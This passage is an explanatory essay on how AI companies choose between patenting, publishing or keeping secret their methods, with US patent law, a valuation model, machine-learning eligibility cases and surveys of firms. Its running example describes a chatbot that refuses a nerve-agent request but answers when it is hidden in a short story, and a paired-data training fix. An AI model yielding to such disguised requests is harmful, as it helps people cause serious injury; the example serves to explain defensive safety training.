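# Patents, publication and secrecy at AI companies, and what the choice reveals about risk

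## Patents, publication and trade secrets: what each requires and protects

A company that invents a new method can patent it, publish it or keep it secret. A patent gives the inventor a temporary legal right to stop others from using the invention, in exchange for describing it in public. Publication, usually in a research paper, lets everyone read about the method and normally lets everyone use it. A trade secret is valuable information that is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

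The choice between patents, publication and secrecy is partly about money. Appropriability is economists' term for how much of the profit from an invention the inventor can capture rather than lose to imitators, and companies disagree about which option offers the most. At companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), the choice also matters to outsiders because some inventions are safety-relevant methods, meaning techniques that make a model's behaviour safer, help people test or monitor it, or could raise risk if they spread.

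Suppose an AI company has trained a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. The chatbot refuses the plain request but answers when a user hides it inside a short story. To fix this, researchers have a second model write thousands of disguised requests, and they pair each with a harmless request in nearly the same words. They train the chatbot on the pairs, penalizing it for answering the dangerous request and, less heavily, for refusing the harmless one. After months of trial and error, they find the ratio of dangerous to harmless examples that works best.

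### Filing for a patent

The company applies to the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). Its application has two main parts, the specification and the claims.

Under the U.S. Code, a patent's specification, or technical description, must be full and clear enough "to enable any person skilled in the art" to make and use the invention. This requirement is called enablement. The inventors must also describe the best way they know of carrying out the invention, although since 2011 a patent can't be struck down for omitting it.

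The claims are numbered sentences at the end that define what others may not do. The broadest claim here might cover any method of training a language model on disguised harmful requests paired with similar harmless ones. A dependent claim would refer to the broad one and add a limit, such as one to four harmless examples for each harmful one. Applicants usually write both kinds because a broad claim is worth more, but a narrow claim is more likely to survive examination.

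To meet the enablement requirement, the company would have to explain the disguised requests, the pairing and the penalties in its specification. But it could probably keep its dataset and trained model secret, because a skilled engineer could build her own. It would not normally have to report how often the chatbot still complies with disguised requests.

Many applicants begin with a provisional application, a cheap placeholder that expires after a year and that the USPTO does not publish. If a company files one on 1 March 2027 and the full application on 1 March 2028, the patent's priority date, the earliest filing date it can claim, is 1 March 2027.

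That date decides what counts as prior art, the earlier public knowledge that prevents a later patent on the same thing. Under the U.S. Code, prior art includes anything patented, described in print, in public use, on sale or otherwise available to the public before the priority date. The invention must also not have been obvious at that date to a person of ordinary skill in the field. So a 2026 university paper on paired training requests that doesn't mention disguising them could still block the application if an examiner decides that the disguise was an obvious next step.

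Someone else's earlier patent application also counts, from its filing date, once it becomes public. If a rival filed on the same idea in January 2027, the company could not have known in March.

A US patent applies only in the United States. To stop imitators in Europe, China or Japan, a company must file there too, normally within a year of its first filing if it wants to keep the priority date. All the filings that cover one invention, in any country, make up a patent family.

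### From publication to expiry

Under 35 USC 122, the USPTO keeps an application confidential at first and publishes it promptly once 18 months have passed from the priority date. For the refusal method, that means shortly after 1 September 2028, only six months after the full application is filed, because the provisional year counts towards the 18 months. An applicant can request earlier publication, which the USPTO says takes about 14 weeks.

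The company can still keep the method secret if it abandons the application before September 2028, in time to stop the office from publishing it. Once published, the description cannot be made secret again and is prior art against later applicants, even if the examiner eventually rejects every claim.

A patent examiner searches the prior art, checks the description and usually objects to something, and the applicant then argues or narrows its claims. Patent lawyer Ryan Schermerhorn (2025) puts the average wait for the examiner's first response at 23.1 months and the whole process at roughly 30 months. On that schedule, the company would get its patent around September 2030, two years after its application became public.

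The examiner may also object that the claims cover an abstract idea, which cannot be patented under US law. According to *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the legal blog Written Description, some AI inventions can still be patented, but this obstacle pushes companies towards secrecy.

A patent gives the company a right to exclude others. Under the U.S. Code, the company can stop them from making, using or selling the invention in the United States and, if the invention is a process, from selling products made by that process. The patent does not give the company permission to use its own method. If an older patent covers all training on paired requests, the company needs a licence from that patent's owner to use its own method.

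The company can also collect a reasonable royalty for use of the invention between publication and grant, if the user had actual notice of the published application and the granted claims are substantially the same as the published ones.

The patent on the refusal method would expire 20 years after the full application, on 1 March 2048, and anyone could then use the method. The provisional year does not count toward the 20 years. If the patent office takes more than 14 months to send its first response, each extra day adds a day to the patent. An application that waited the average 23.1 months would gain about nine months, less any delay the applicant caused.

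### When a patent becomes public later, or sooner

An applicant that files only in the United States can opt out of the 18-month rule. According to *Requests for Nonpublication*, a chapter of the USPTO's examination manual, the applicant must make the request when it files the application. It must also certify that it has not filed, and will not file, for the same invention in a country or under a treaty that requires publication at 18 months. An applicant that is undecided about making such a filing cannot certify this. If it later makes one, it must withdraw the request beforehand or notify the office within 45 days afterward, or it loses the application.

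With such a request, the refusal method would become public only when the patent was granted, around September 2030. If no patent were granted, the application would normally stay confidential permanently. The applicant would give up patent protection everywhere else.

At least one large technology company has used this option heavily. *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, a post from the Antonin Scalia Law School that is sharply critical of Google, examined 100 randomly chosen patents granted in 2014 to each of the ten largest recipients of US patents that year. Google had requested nonpublication for 80 of its 100, Qualcomm for one, and the other eight companies for none. One Google application from November 2011 became public only in December 2014. The figures cover a single year, well before the present generation of AI models, and don't establish what Google has done since.

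Two smaller exceptions also delay or reduce what outsiders see. The office does not publish an application if disclosure would harm national security. An applicant whose foreign filings contain less detail than its US application may have the office publish a US version redacted to match them.

Fast-track examination can make a method public sooner. For an extra fee, which Schermerhorn gives as $4,515 for a large company, the USPTO's Track One programme examines an application ahead of its turn. He reports that these applications typically finish within about five months. If the company skipped the provisional and filed a full fast-track application on 1 March 2027, it could hold a patent by about August 2027, and the patent would make the method public about thirteen months ahead of the normal date. VK Law's guide, *Working Within the USPTO Track 1 Limits*, gives a longer estimate of up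 to twelve months from the office's acceptance of the request to a final decision, which would still come before the 18-month mark.

The USPTO caps the number of requests for prioritized examination it accepts each year, and the cap has been rising. Its *2025 Increase of the Annual Limit on Accepted Requests for Prioritized Examination* (2025) raised the cap from 15,000 to 20,000, after the office received more than 15,000 requests in fiscal year 2024.

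### Publishing a paper

Now suppose the researchers post a paper on 1 March 2027 and the company does not apply for a patent. From that day the paper is prior art against every other inventor, so rivals can no longer patent what the paper describes, although they could patent a non-obvious improvement.

The paper can also count against its own authors, though the rules differ by country. Many countries have a grace period, a span before filing in which inventors can disclose an invention without losing the right to patent it. In the United States it lasts one year, so the company could still apply there until 1 March 2028. Under the US rule, if another group publishes the same method after the authors do, that publication does not count against them either.

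Europe applies a strict rule of absolute novelty. According to the European Patent Office's guide *Patentability*, anything available to the public anywhere in the world before the filing or priority date is prior art. The only exceptions are for disclosures in the six months before filing that result from evident abuse (such as a leak by someone who broke a confidence) or display at certain official exhibitions. A paper that the researchers posted themselves before filing fits neither exception, so the company would lose its European patent rights to the invention the same day.

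China also has only narrow six-month exceptions, including a first presentation at a prescribed academic or technical meeting and disclosure by a third party without consent. Mondaq's *Unitary Patent Series Part 1 Grace Period Provisions* explains that even under these exceptions, if someone else independently makes the same invention and files first, that filing defeats the original inventor's application.

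In most large economies outside the United States, publishing a paper no longer destroys patent rights at once. Japan, South Korea and New Zealand have all adopted grace periods, which let inventors file for a patent after publishing. Patentology (2022), an Australian patent blog, counted Europe and China as the only major jurisdictions without a full one. The terms vary a good deal. *Certain Aspects of National/Regional Patent Laws* (2025), a table of national rules kept by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), lists Albania's period as six months.

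With a grace period, an inventor can publish an invention, wait up to a year to file for a patent, and then keep the application unpublished for another 18 months. According to the EPO's *Users respond on grace period for patents*, the public may therefore have to wait as long as 30 months, instead of 18, to learn whether a patent is coming.

A company that wants both a paper and worldwide patents can file its patent application first and post the paper the next day. It then gives up the 18 months of confidentiality but none of its patent rights.

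The enablement requirement for patents does not apply to papers. The researchers' paper could describe the disguised pairs but omit the ratio that took them months to find. It could also include far more than a patent would need, such as their code, their data and the cases in which the chatbot still fails.

### Keeping a trade secret

A company doesn't have to file anything or pay a fee to have a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code, almost any technical or business information can qualify if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

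The recipe for the refusal training, including the ratio and the instructions to the second model, easily fits the definition of a trade secret. The blog Written Description also lists a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot) as possible trade secrets. It is less settled which measures count as reasonable protection once the product is on sale. The blog suggests that passwords, other security measures and restrictive terms of use help a company's case, but that a secret any user can extract with a simple prompt arguably had no reasonable protection.

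Trade secret protection lasts as long as the information stays secret, which could be a few days or far longer than a patent's 20 years. It also doesn't require a human inventor. If an AI system devised the refusal method with no human contribution, no one could patent it in the United States, where the inventor must be a natural person, but the company could still hold it as a trade secret.

Trade secret law protects against the use of improper means to obtain a secret, including theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. The company could therefore sue a rival that paid an employee for the training recipe. A court could order the rival to stop using it and award damages, and could add up to twice that amount if the rival acted wilfully and maliciously.

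The same statute expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. If a rival's researchers discover disguised pairs independently, they may use them, publish them or try to patent them, and the company has no trade secret claim. The same is true if a rival works out the method by lawfully studying the chatbot's refusals. A patent would have covered a rival who invented the method independently, since independent invention is not a defense to infringement.

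Trade secrets are also hard to protect when employees change jobs. A federal court cannot stop a researcher from joining a competitor merely because of what she knows, and it can set conditions on her new job only if there is evidence that she threatens to misuse the secret.

Outsiders might never learn that the refusal method exists unless a disclosure law requires the company to reveal something about its training. The table compares the routes under US law and includes the average times that Schermerhorn reports.

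| Route | What becomes public | When | Who may use the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patent application | Specification and claims | 18 months after the priority date | Anyone until grant, perhaps owing a royalty later; then the owner's licensees; anyone after expiry |
| US-only application with a nonpublication request | Specification and claims, but only if the office grants a patent | At grant, about 30 months after the full application | Anyone until grant; then the owner's licensees; anyone after expiry |
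| Fast-track application | Specification and claims | At grant, about five months after the full application | The owner's licensees; anyone after expiry |
| Paper | Whatever the authors include | The day they post it | Anyone, unless another patent covers the method |
| Trade secret | Nothing, unless it leaks or the company reveals it | No set date | The company and those it permits, plus anyone who finds the method independently or by lawful reverse engineering |

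## How a company weighs a patent against secrecy

The company with the refusal method wants the route that will keep rivals from sharing its profit for longest. The choice depends on how soon rivals could learn the method without the company's help, and on whether a patent would actually stop them from using it.

### What the company has to estimate

Rivals can copy some inventions, such as a button that lets chatbot users edit an earlier message, as soon as they see the product. A training method is harder to see. A rival could send the company's chatbot thousands of disguised requests and learn that it refuses them unusually well, but would struggle to work out from the refusals that the company had trained on pairs, let alone in what ratio.

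Visibility also affects how useful a patent would be, because the owner can't sue without knowing that someone is infringing. Law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *New Eyes on AI*, asks how anyone would detect infringement of a patent on model training, which companies do in private. Written Description points out that if outsiders can't readily discover a method, its owner will probably have just as much trouble finding out who else is using it. Patents on methods that are easy to hide are therefore often harder to enforce.

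Rivals may also find the method independently. The economist Mosel (2012) argues in *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* that this is fairly likely, because market demands and technical standards limit the directions in which an industry can develop. Only a patent gives the company a claim against a second inventor, and the company must file first. If the second inventor files instead, the company may have to defend its own use of the method.

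Obsolescence is another factor, since a patent lasts 20 years but a training method may be useful for only two or three. Law student Sidney Wright, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, says that the patent process often outlasts the technology's commercial life. Google DeepMind filed a US application on one training method in January 2019, and in September 2025 the patent office was still rejecting it.

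Finally, a patent can fail in court. When the owner sues, the defendant can argue that the method was obvious, that the patent doesn't explain it well enough for a skilled person to use it, or that the law doesn't allow patents on that kind of method. Economists therefore often treat a patent as a probabilistic right, one that works only if a court upholds it.

### A simple model

Suppose the method earns the company an extra V a year for as long as no rival has it. Three rates reduce what the future gains are worth today:

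- r, the discount rate, because money later is worth less than money now;
- d, the obsolescence rate, at which newer methods make this one less useful;
- k, the leak rate, at which rivals get hold of the method, whether through departing staff, reverse engineering or independent discovery.

If the company keeps the method secret, all three rates (r, d and k) apply. The expected gain t years from now, valued today, is V times e^(−(r+d+k)t), and the total over all future years is V/(r+d+k).

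A patent removes k, because rivals who learn the method still may not use it. But it does so only with some probability q, the chance that the company can enforce it. A long patent is therefore worth about qV/(r+d). Patenting is the better choice when

q > (r+d)/(r+d+k).

The model leaves out all costs, including filing fees, lawyers and security. It also assumes that an enforceable patent stops every rival from the first day, and that if the patent is unenforceable, rivals copy the invention at once because they can learn how from the published application. The probability q must account for every step needed to enforce the patent. If there is a 50% chance that the office grants the patent and a court upholds it (both together), and a 20% chance that the company catches the infringer, q is 0.1.

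The numbers in the table are illustrative. Both cases use r = 0.1 and d = 0.5, so a method loses about 40% of its usefulness each year. At a leak rate of 0.4, the secret lasts two and a half years on average, and at a rate of 5, it lasts about ten weeks.

| | Training recipe | Visible screen feature |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate k | 0.4 | 5 |
| Chance of enforcing a patent, q | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of q above which patenting wins | 0.6 | 0.11 |
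| Value of secrecy | V | 0.18V |
| Value of a patent | 0.17V | 0.83V |

The company should keep the recipe secret and patent the feature, and neither decision is close. With q at 0.1, patenting the recipe would be better than secrecy only if the company expected the secret to last less than ten weeks.

Secrecy is more attractive when a method becomes obsolete quickly. If the recipe lost only 5% of its usefulness a year, the patent would be the better choice at any q above 0.27, compared with 0.6 at the faster rate. A leak after two and a half years does much more harm to a method that would have been useful for decades than to one that is nearly obsolete by then.

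The assumption that a patent works from the first day overstates its value, because the company can't sue anyone until the patent office grants it. Suppose rivals copy the screen feature as fast as before and the patent is granted after 30 months. By then, discounting and obsolescence have removed 78% of the feature's value. Counting the early head start, the patent route is worth about 0.37V, which is less than half the figure in the table but still twice the value of secrecy. A fast-track patent granted in five months would raise this to about 0.8V. Both figures leave out any royalties the company could collect for the period before grant.

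### Whether firms hide their biggest inventions

For a long time, many lawyers thought a company would almost always choose a patent over secrecy if it could get one. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court called it a "remote" possibility that an inventor with a patentable invention would rely on trade secret law instead. David Friedman, William Landes and Richard Posner (1991) summed up the reasoning that trade secret law protects less than patent law, so "no rational person with a patentable invention would fail to seek a patent."

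Mosel quotes that line as a statement of the traditional view, but Friedman, Landes and Posner reported the view in order to reject it. Hall, Helmers and colleagues (2014), in *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property*, quote the passage with its next sentence, "This reasoning is incorrect." Friedman, Landes and Posner argue that an inventor can sensibly choose secrecy if a patent would cost too much for what the invention is worth, or if she expects to keep the secret for longer than a patent would last.

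James Anton and Dennis Yao argued in "Little Patents and Big Secrets" (2004) that firms patent their small inventions and mostly keep the large ones secret. As Mosel explains it, the argument depends on what a rival does after reading a patent that might not hold up in court. Copying gives the rival the benefit of the invention but risks damages.

Suppose there is an even chance that a court would uphold a patent and award the owner 10% of a copier's sales. Copying then costs a rival an expected 5% of its sales. If the invention would cut the rival's costs by only 2% of sales, copying isn't worth the risk, and even a doubtful patent gives full protection. If it would save the rival 30% of sales, the rival copies it. The owner of the larger invention would have done better to keep it secret, since the patent disclosed how to catch up and left the owner with only a lawsuit.

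This result depends on patents being weak. If courts nearly always upheld them and awarded heavy damages, copying a large invention would not be profitable either.

Mosel added the cost of patenting, which matters most for small inventions, and the chance that two firms make the same invention at the same time. Anton and Yao had left out both. A secret is worth little when a rival has it too, but a patent still lets one firm exclude the other. These two factors alone reverse the prediction, so that firms patent their large inventions to protect themselves against a second inventor and leave the small ones unpatented.

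In Mosel's model, which combines all the factors, if patents are strong, firms patent more as inventions get larger. If patents are weak, firms patent medium-sized inventions, because small ones aren't worth the fees and rivals would copy large ones despite the patent.

He tested this on a 2004 European survey, using firms with fewer than 50 employees in 14 countries. He first measured the size of an invention by whether the product was new to the whole market or only to the firm. By that measure, firms were more likely to patent bigger innovations, which supports the traditional view. This held across countries and industries, except in information and communication technology. He then measured size by the share of the firm's turnover from the new product, and found the inverted U. None of his estimates pointed to Anton and Yao's pattern on its own.

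This is evidence against a simple rule that big inventions stay secret, but it doesn't carry over easily to AI companies. The survey covered patenting but not secrecy, so Mosel had to assume that firms kept secret whatever they did not patent. He also knew only what each firm did overall, not what it did with each invention. Filing fees are a bigger burden for a small firm than for Google, though more than a quarter of the firms in the sample belonged to larger groups. The industry closest to AI was also the one that didn't fit the pattern.

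The disagreement matters less than it seems for a training recipe, which is valuable but whose patent would be weak. Mosel's combined model and Anton and Yao's model both predict secrecy for large inventions with weak patents. In broader surveys, companies also tend to rank secrecy above patents as a way to protect inventions.

### Patenting one part and hiding the rest

A company can choose between a patent and secrecy for each invention in a product. A chatbot, for example, contains many inventions, and the company can sort them by how easily rivals could learn each one.

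Suppose the refusal method comes with a screen feature that shows users which part of a request caused the refusal. If the feature and the recipe have the values from the table and each earns V a year, patenting both is worth V in total, keeping both secret is worth 1.18V, and patenting the feature while keeping the recipe secret is worth 1.83V.

This works only if the patent on one part doesn't reveal the other. If the patent helped rivals enough to double the recipe's leak rate to 0.8, the split would be worth 1.55V, still more than either alternative.

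The company can also patent part of a method and keep the rest secret. It could claim training on disguised pairs in the patent and leave out the dataset, the instructions to the second model and the trained weights. Rivals would then know the general approach, and might infringe the patent if they used it, but they would have to repeat much of the trial and error.

The enablement requirement limits what a company can keep secret when it patents an approach. A company that claims a particular ratio must disclose it. If it claims the whole approach but withholds a ratio that others would need to get good results, a court might find the disclosure insufficient.

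A company can also publish part of its technology and still protect other parts. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google researchers described its broad outline in a 2017 paper. That still left room for patents on specific versions of its attention mechanism, the component that relates each word to the others. A company could publish the outline, patent a specific version and keep the model's weights secret.

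A company can't use a method in secret for years and then patent it when a leak looks likely. The Supreme Court noted in 1974 that an inventor who relies on secrecy forfeits the right to a US patent after one year of use. In practice, the company has to choose between a patent and secrecy at about the time it launches the product.

### Whether US law allows patents on machine learning

The chance of enforcing a patent depends heavily on whether machine learning methods are eligible for patents. Section 101 of the patent statute covers any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter, but the Supreme Court has excluded laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas from patent protection. Mathematical calculations count as abstract ideas, and a training method consists largely of calculations.

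Courts decide whether an invention is eligible for a patent with a two-step test from *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). They first ask whether the claims are directed to an abstract idea. For software, the answer often depends on whether the claimed invention improves how the computer works or only uses a computer as a tool. If the claims are directed to an abstract idea, the court looks for an "inventive concept" that makes them significantly more than a claim to the idea itself.

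The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, first applied the test to machine learning in April 2025, in *Recentive v. Fox*. Recentive held patents on using machine learning to schedule events and plan which programmes to broadcast where. The court held that patents that use generic machine learning in a particular setting, without claiming a specific way to improve the machine learning, are not eligible, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb in *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025). Recentive's claims included repeated retraining on new data, but the court considered that an ordinary part of machine learning. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in December 2025 (*Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, 2025).

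Meanwhile the patent office was becoming more receptive to AI patents. The turning point was the Google DeepMind application on "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while learning a new one. DeepMind's method trains a model on one task and estimates how important each of its weights is to that task. It then trains the model on a second task with a penalty for changing the important weights, so the model can learn the second task without losing the first.

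In March 2025 the appeal board of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) upheld an examiner's rejection of every claim in a patent application for obviousness. The board also rejected the claims for covering an abstract idea. That September, in *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), a panel led by the USPTO's director, John Squires, threw out the second rejection. The panel accepted that the claims contained a mathematical calculation, but it found that they improved "how the machine learning model itself operates". One model could handle several tasks, which saved storage and made the system simpler. Squires also wrote that shutting AI inventions out of the patent system would endanger American leadership in the field.

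The panel did not disturb the finding of obviousness. DeepMind won the argument over eligibility and still had no patent.

The office made the decision binding on its own examiners and judges in November 2025. A month later, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added it to the examiners' manual, which now lists a training method that preserves earlier knowledge as an example of a real improvement to computers. Under the new text, the specification must describe the improvement in enough detail for a skilled person to recognize it, and a bare assertion isn't enough. The claims must also include the steps that produce the improvement. An applicant therefore has a reason to explain more about why the method works, which a company with a valuable method would like to keep secret.

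According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026), by February 2026 the US patent office was treating AI inventions more favourably under section 101 than it had in years.

Later that month, however, the Federal Circuit ruled against a patent on answering questions in ordinary language in *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026). Rensselaer argued that no one had used this type of AI, called case-based reasoning, to process language before. The court replied that whether an invention is new is a separate question from whether it is eligible for a patent.

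In July 2026 the same court decided *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, about software that checks photographs of teeth to see whether an orthodontic aligner fits. One claim required training the model on more than 1,000 labelled dental images. As law firm Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* explains, the court considered training on images from the relevant field conventional and found the claims ineligible. Neither ruling binds later panels, but in both the court readily applied *Recentive*. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court denied two more petitions about the patent eligibility of computer-related inventions (Brachmann 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*).

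According to *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility* (Osenga, 2026), a bill in Congress, the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, would replace the judge-made exceptions to patent eligibility with a narrower list, and the Senate Judiciary Committee was due to examine it in July 2026. Osenga, a law professor, supports changing the law.

An AI company is more likely to get a patent from the patent office now than in early 2025, but its chances in court have not clearly improved, and the office's guidance doesn't bind judges. The office and the courts aren't in direct conflict. In *Rensselaer*, the Federal Circuit contrasted generic uses of AI with claims that improve the algorithm or machine learning itself, and DeepMind's method seems to be the second kind. But no court has yet had to say whether it agrees with *Desjardins*.

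The refusal method's chances would depend largely on how the lawyers wrote the claims. A claim to training a standard model on disguised dangerous requests looks uncomfortably like the dental patent, since only the data is new. The company would have a better chance if it claimed the two penalties and explained how they let the model refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones. Other safety training that applies a standard procedure to carefully chosen data would face the same difficulty.

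### Know-how and computing power

A company can also profit from an invention that everyone knows about. Economist David Teece (1986) explained how with two factors. One is appropriability, here meaning how well the inventor can control the knowledge behind the invention. The other is complementary assets, the things besides the invention that a firm needs to profit from it, such as factories, a distribution network or a trusted brand. When a few firms hold these assets, they can make most of the money even if the idea is freely available. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of synthetic insulin, a market that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after their formulation patents expired.

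Azoulay and colleagues apply Teece's framework to AI companies and think patents do little to protect a leading model from imitation. Much AI research may be too abstract to qualify, and patent examination is slow compared with the pace of the field. Companies still apply, and Azoulay and colleagues compare their applications to lottery tickets, which are cheap enough to be worth buying even though most will pay nothing.

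They put more weight on knowledge that is never patented or published. The principles behind training a model are in textbooks, but choosing an architecture, cleaning the data, tuning the settings and designing the human feedback are closer to a craft, learned by trial and error alongside people who already know how. The authors compare this to the early years of genetic engineering, when the science was public but the technique spread slowly because newcomers had to learn it by working with the pioneers. Companies can also keep their weights and training data secret.

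But Azoulay and colleagues don't expect secrecy to hold off competitors for good either. They think the lasting advantage lies in complementary assets, most obviously computing power. They cite Meta's plan to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, at a retail cost of roughly $10 billion. Even if Meta gave away the weights of a model it trained on them, it would still control the machines needed to train the next one. The other assets they list include private data, what a company learns from its users and, more surprisingly, safety and governance procedures. On that view, a good method for training refusals is partly a commercial advantage.

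Suppose the company in the simple model also has complementary assets, such as more computing power and more customers than its rivals, that let it keep 80% of its gain after they copy the recipe. Secrecy is then worth 1.53V and a patent 1.37V. Secrecy is still better, but by 0.17V instead of 0.83V. In general, complementary assets don't change which option is better in this model, but they shrink the difference, so factors the model leaves out, such as legal fees or the wish to hire researchers who want to publish, can decide the choice.

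Azoulay and colleagues describe their conclusion about secrecy as guarded. AI talent was scarce when they wrote, and they expect that as it becomes less scarce, engineers who change jobs will carry know-how between companies. In the model, this raises the leak rate. If the rate rose from 0.4 to 1, so that a recipe stayed secret for a year on average, secrecy would be worth about 0.63V without complementary assets. The company would lose more than a third of the recipe's value to rivals but would still have no reason to patent it, since the patent would be worth only 0.17V.

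## What surveys of companies found about patents and secrecy

Trade secrets aren't public, so economists can't count how often companies choose secrecy over patents, and most of what they know comes from surveys. Surveys since the early 1980s have found that companies trust patents less than the Supreme Court assumed in *Kewanee*. Companies trust patents least for methods they use out of public view. An AI company's training recipe, the combination of data, settings and procedures that produces a model, is that kind of method.

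### The Yale survey

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, reported answers from 650 senior research managers at US manufacturers, covering 130 lines of business. They asked each manager about the typical company in the industry, so that nobody had to reveal their own employer's policy. The managers rated several ways of protecting an invention on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), once for new products and once for new processes (ways of making something).

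| Way of protecting an invention | Average score, new processes | Average score, new products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time (being first) | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Learning curve (gaining experience quickly) | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Secrecy scored about 0.8 points higher than patents for processes and about 0.8 points lower for products. Levin and colleagues attribute this difference to what rivals can see. Companies want to advertise and sell new products, and rivals can then buy them and take them apart. A process can stay inside the factory, and patenting it might reveal to rivals that it exists and how it works.

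Managers rated being first above both patents and secrecy. For processes, those who rated lead time highly tended to rate secrecy and the learning curve highly too, while their patent ratings had little connection with any of these. That would make sense if secrecy works mainly by lengthening a head start, since a company that hides its method for an extra year also gets another year of practice with it.

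A few industries rely on patents more than the averages suggest. Drug companies gave product patents 6.5, compared with 4.5 for semiconductor companies and 3.4 for computer companies. Among the 18 industries with ten or more replies, drugs was the only one where most managers ranked product patents above every alternative. Levin and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is that it is easy to check whether two molecules are identical, but much harder to tell whether parts of two complicated systems do the same job in the same way. It would be similarly hard to tell whether a rival's training procedure infringes a patent.

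The managers also scored the reasons why patents fail. The highest-scoring reason, at 5.49 for processes and 5.09 for products, was that competitors could legally "invent around" a patent, reaching the same result in a way its claims don't cover. Disclosing too much information in the patent document averaged 4.19 for processes, and only 16 of the 130 lines of business scored it as high as 6. Economic models of the choice between patents and secrecy tend to concentrate on disclosure, which these managers considered a smaller problem than inventing around.

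Respondents were less concerned that technology moved too fast for patents to matter. That statement averaged 3.40 for processes, among the lowest scores on the list. This seems to count against the idea that quick obsolescence pushes companies towards secrecy, but industries differed a good deal. A fifth of them scored the statement 4.3 or higher, and AI today would surely be near the top.

Levin and colleagues also asked how long a competent rival would need to duplicate an invention. For a major unpatented process, the median answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 lines of business. For an ordinary unpatented process, it was a year or less in 74 of the 129. The illustrative training recipe that stays secret for two and a half years on average would be typical of a major manufacturing process in the 1980s. Patents usually made copying slower and more expensive. But in some industries,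 as many as fourteen for one type of invention, managers reported that a patent made copying cheaper or quicker. Managers in a disproportionate number of those industries also complained about disclosure.

### The Carnegie Mellon and European surveys

In 1994 Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh put similar questions to research labs in US manufacturing in the Carnegie Mellon survey, published in 2000. They asked what share of a lab's innovations each mechanism had protected effectively. Hall and colleagues tabulate the answers from 1,165 large companies. On average, the companies reported that secrecy had protected 51% of both product and process innovations. Lead time had protected 53% of product innovations and 38% of process innovations, and patents 35% and 23%.

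Secrecy now ranked ahead of patents for products as well. The two surveys asked different questions, so their scores can't be compared directly, but the ranking had changed since the early 1980s.

The Carnegie Mellon labs nevertheless applied for patents on 49% of their product innovations and 31% of their process innovations, according to *What Proportion of Knowledge is Patented?* (de Rassenfosse, 2025), a short review of this research. Economists call such a share the propensity to patent, though the strict definition counts only patentable inventions. The Carnegie Mellon figures cover all innovations, including some that no patent office would accept. This may explain part of the gap between products and processes, because the Yale managers said that lack of patentability was a bigger obstacle for processes.

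In Edwin Mansfield's earlier survey of about 100 US manufacturers (1986), companies patented 84% of their patentable inventions in the industries where patents mattered most, and still patented 66% where patents mattered little, according to Hall and colleagues.

Companies often want patents for reasons other than stopping imitators, so a company that patents a method doesn't necessarily expect the patent to protect it. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh found that companies used patents to block competitors, improve their reputation and strengthen their position in negotiations. Executives told Levin and colleagues that patents helped them measure the performance of research staff, and that some developing countries would admit a foreign company only if it licensed technology to a local one.

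Anthony Arundel and Isabelle Kabla (1998) studied 604 of Europe's largest industrial companies in the early 1990s. According to de Rassenfosse, the companies sought patents on an average of 36% of their product innovations and 25% of their process innovations. Pharmaceutical companies sought patents on close to 80% of their product innovations, and makers of precision instruments on close to 50% of their process innovations. Textile companies had the lowest rates for both products and processes. Companies that exported to the United States or Japan were more likely to patent.

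Patenting rates differ between the American and European surveys, but in both, companies patented processes about two-thirds as often as products. De Rassenfosse explains the lower rate for processes the same way the Yale researchers did.

Broader samples show much lower rates. *Measuring Innovation and the Propensity to Patent*, which used innovation surveys from Belgium, Norway and Germany, found that companies patented 7.6% of process innovations and 9.6% of service innovations. The rate for services is relevant to AI because companies mostly sell access to their leading models as an online service, and customers never receive a copy of the model.

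The companies in this research most like AI start-ups are probably the software companies in the Berkeley Patent Survey, which covered around 1,300 young American biotech and software companies in 2008. According to Hall and colleagues' summary, software start-ups largely avoided patents and considered lead time their best protection. They said that patents cost too much to enforce and were fairly easy to invent around. When asked why they didn't patent, they put cost ahead of disclosure, while the biotech companies worried more about disclosure. The software companies had apparently ruled out patents before disclosure became a concern.

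### The US Census data

These surveys mostly drew on selected groups of companies. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, used the much larger Business R&D and Innovation Survey, which the US Census Bureau sent to more than 40,000 companies a year. They pooled the answers from 2008 to 2015, left out foreign-owned companies, and weighted the rest to represent all American non-farm businesses with at least five employees. They also matched the companies to patent records, and counted a company as a patenting firm if, within two years before or after the survey, it applied for a patent that the patent office eventually granted.

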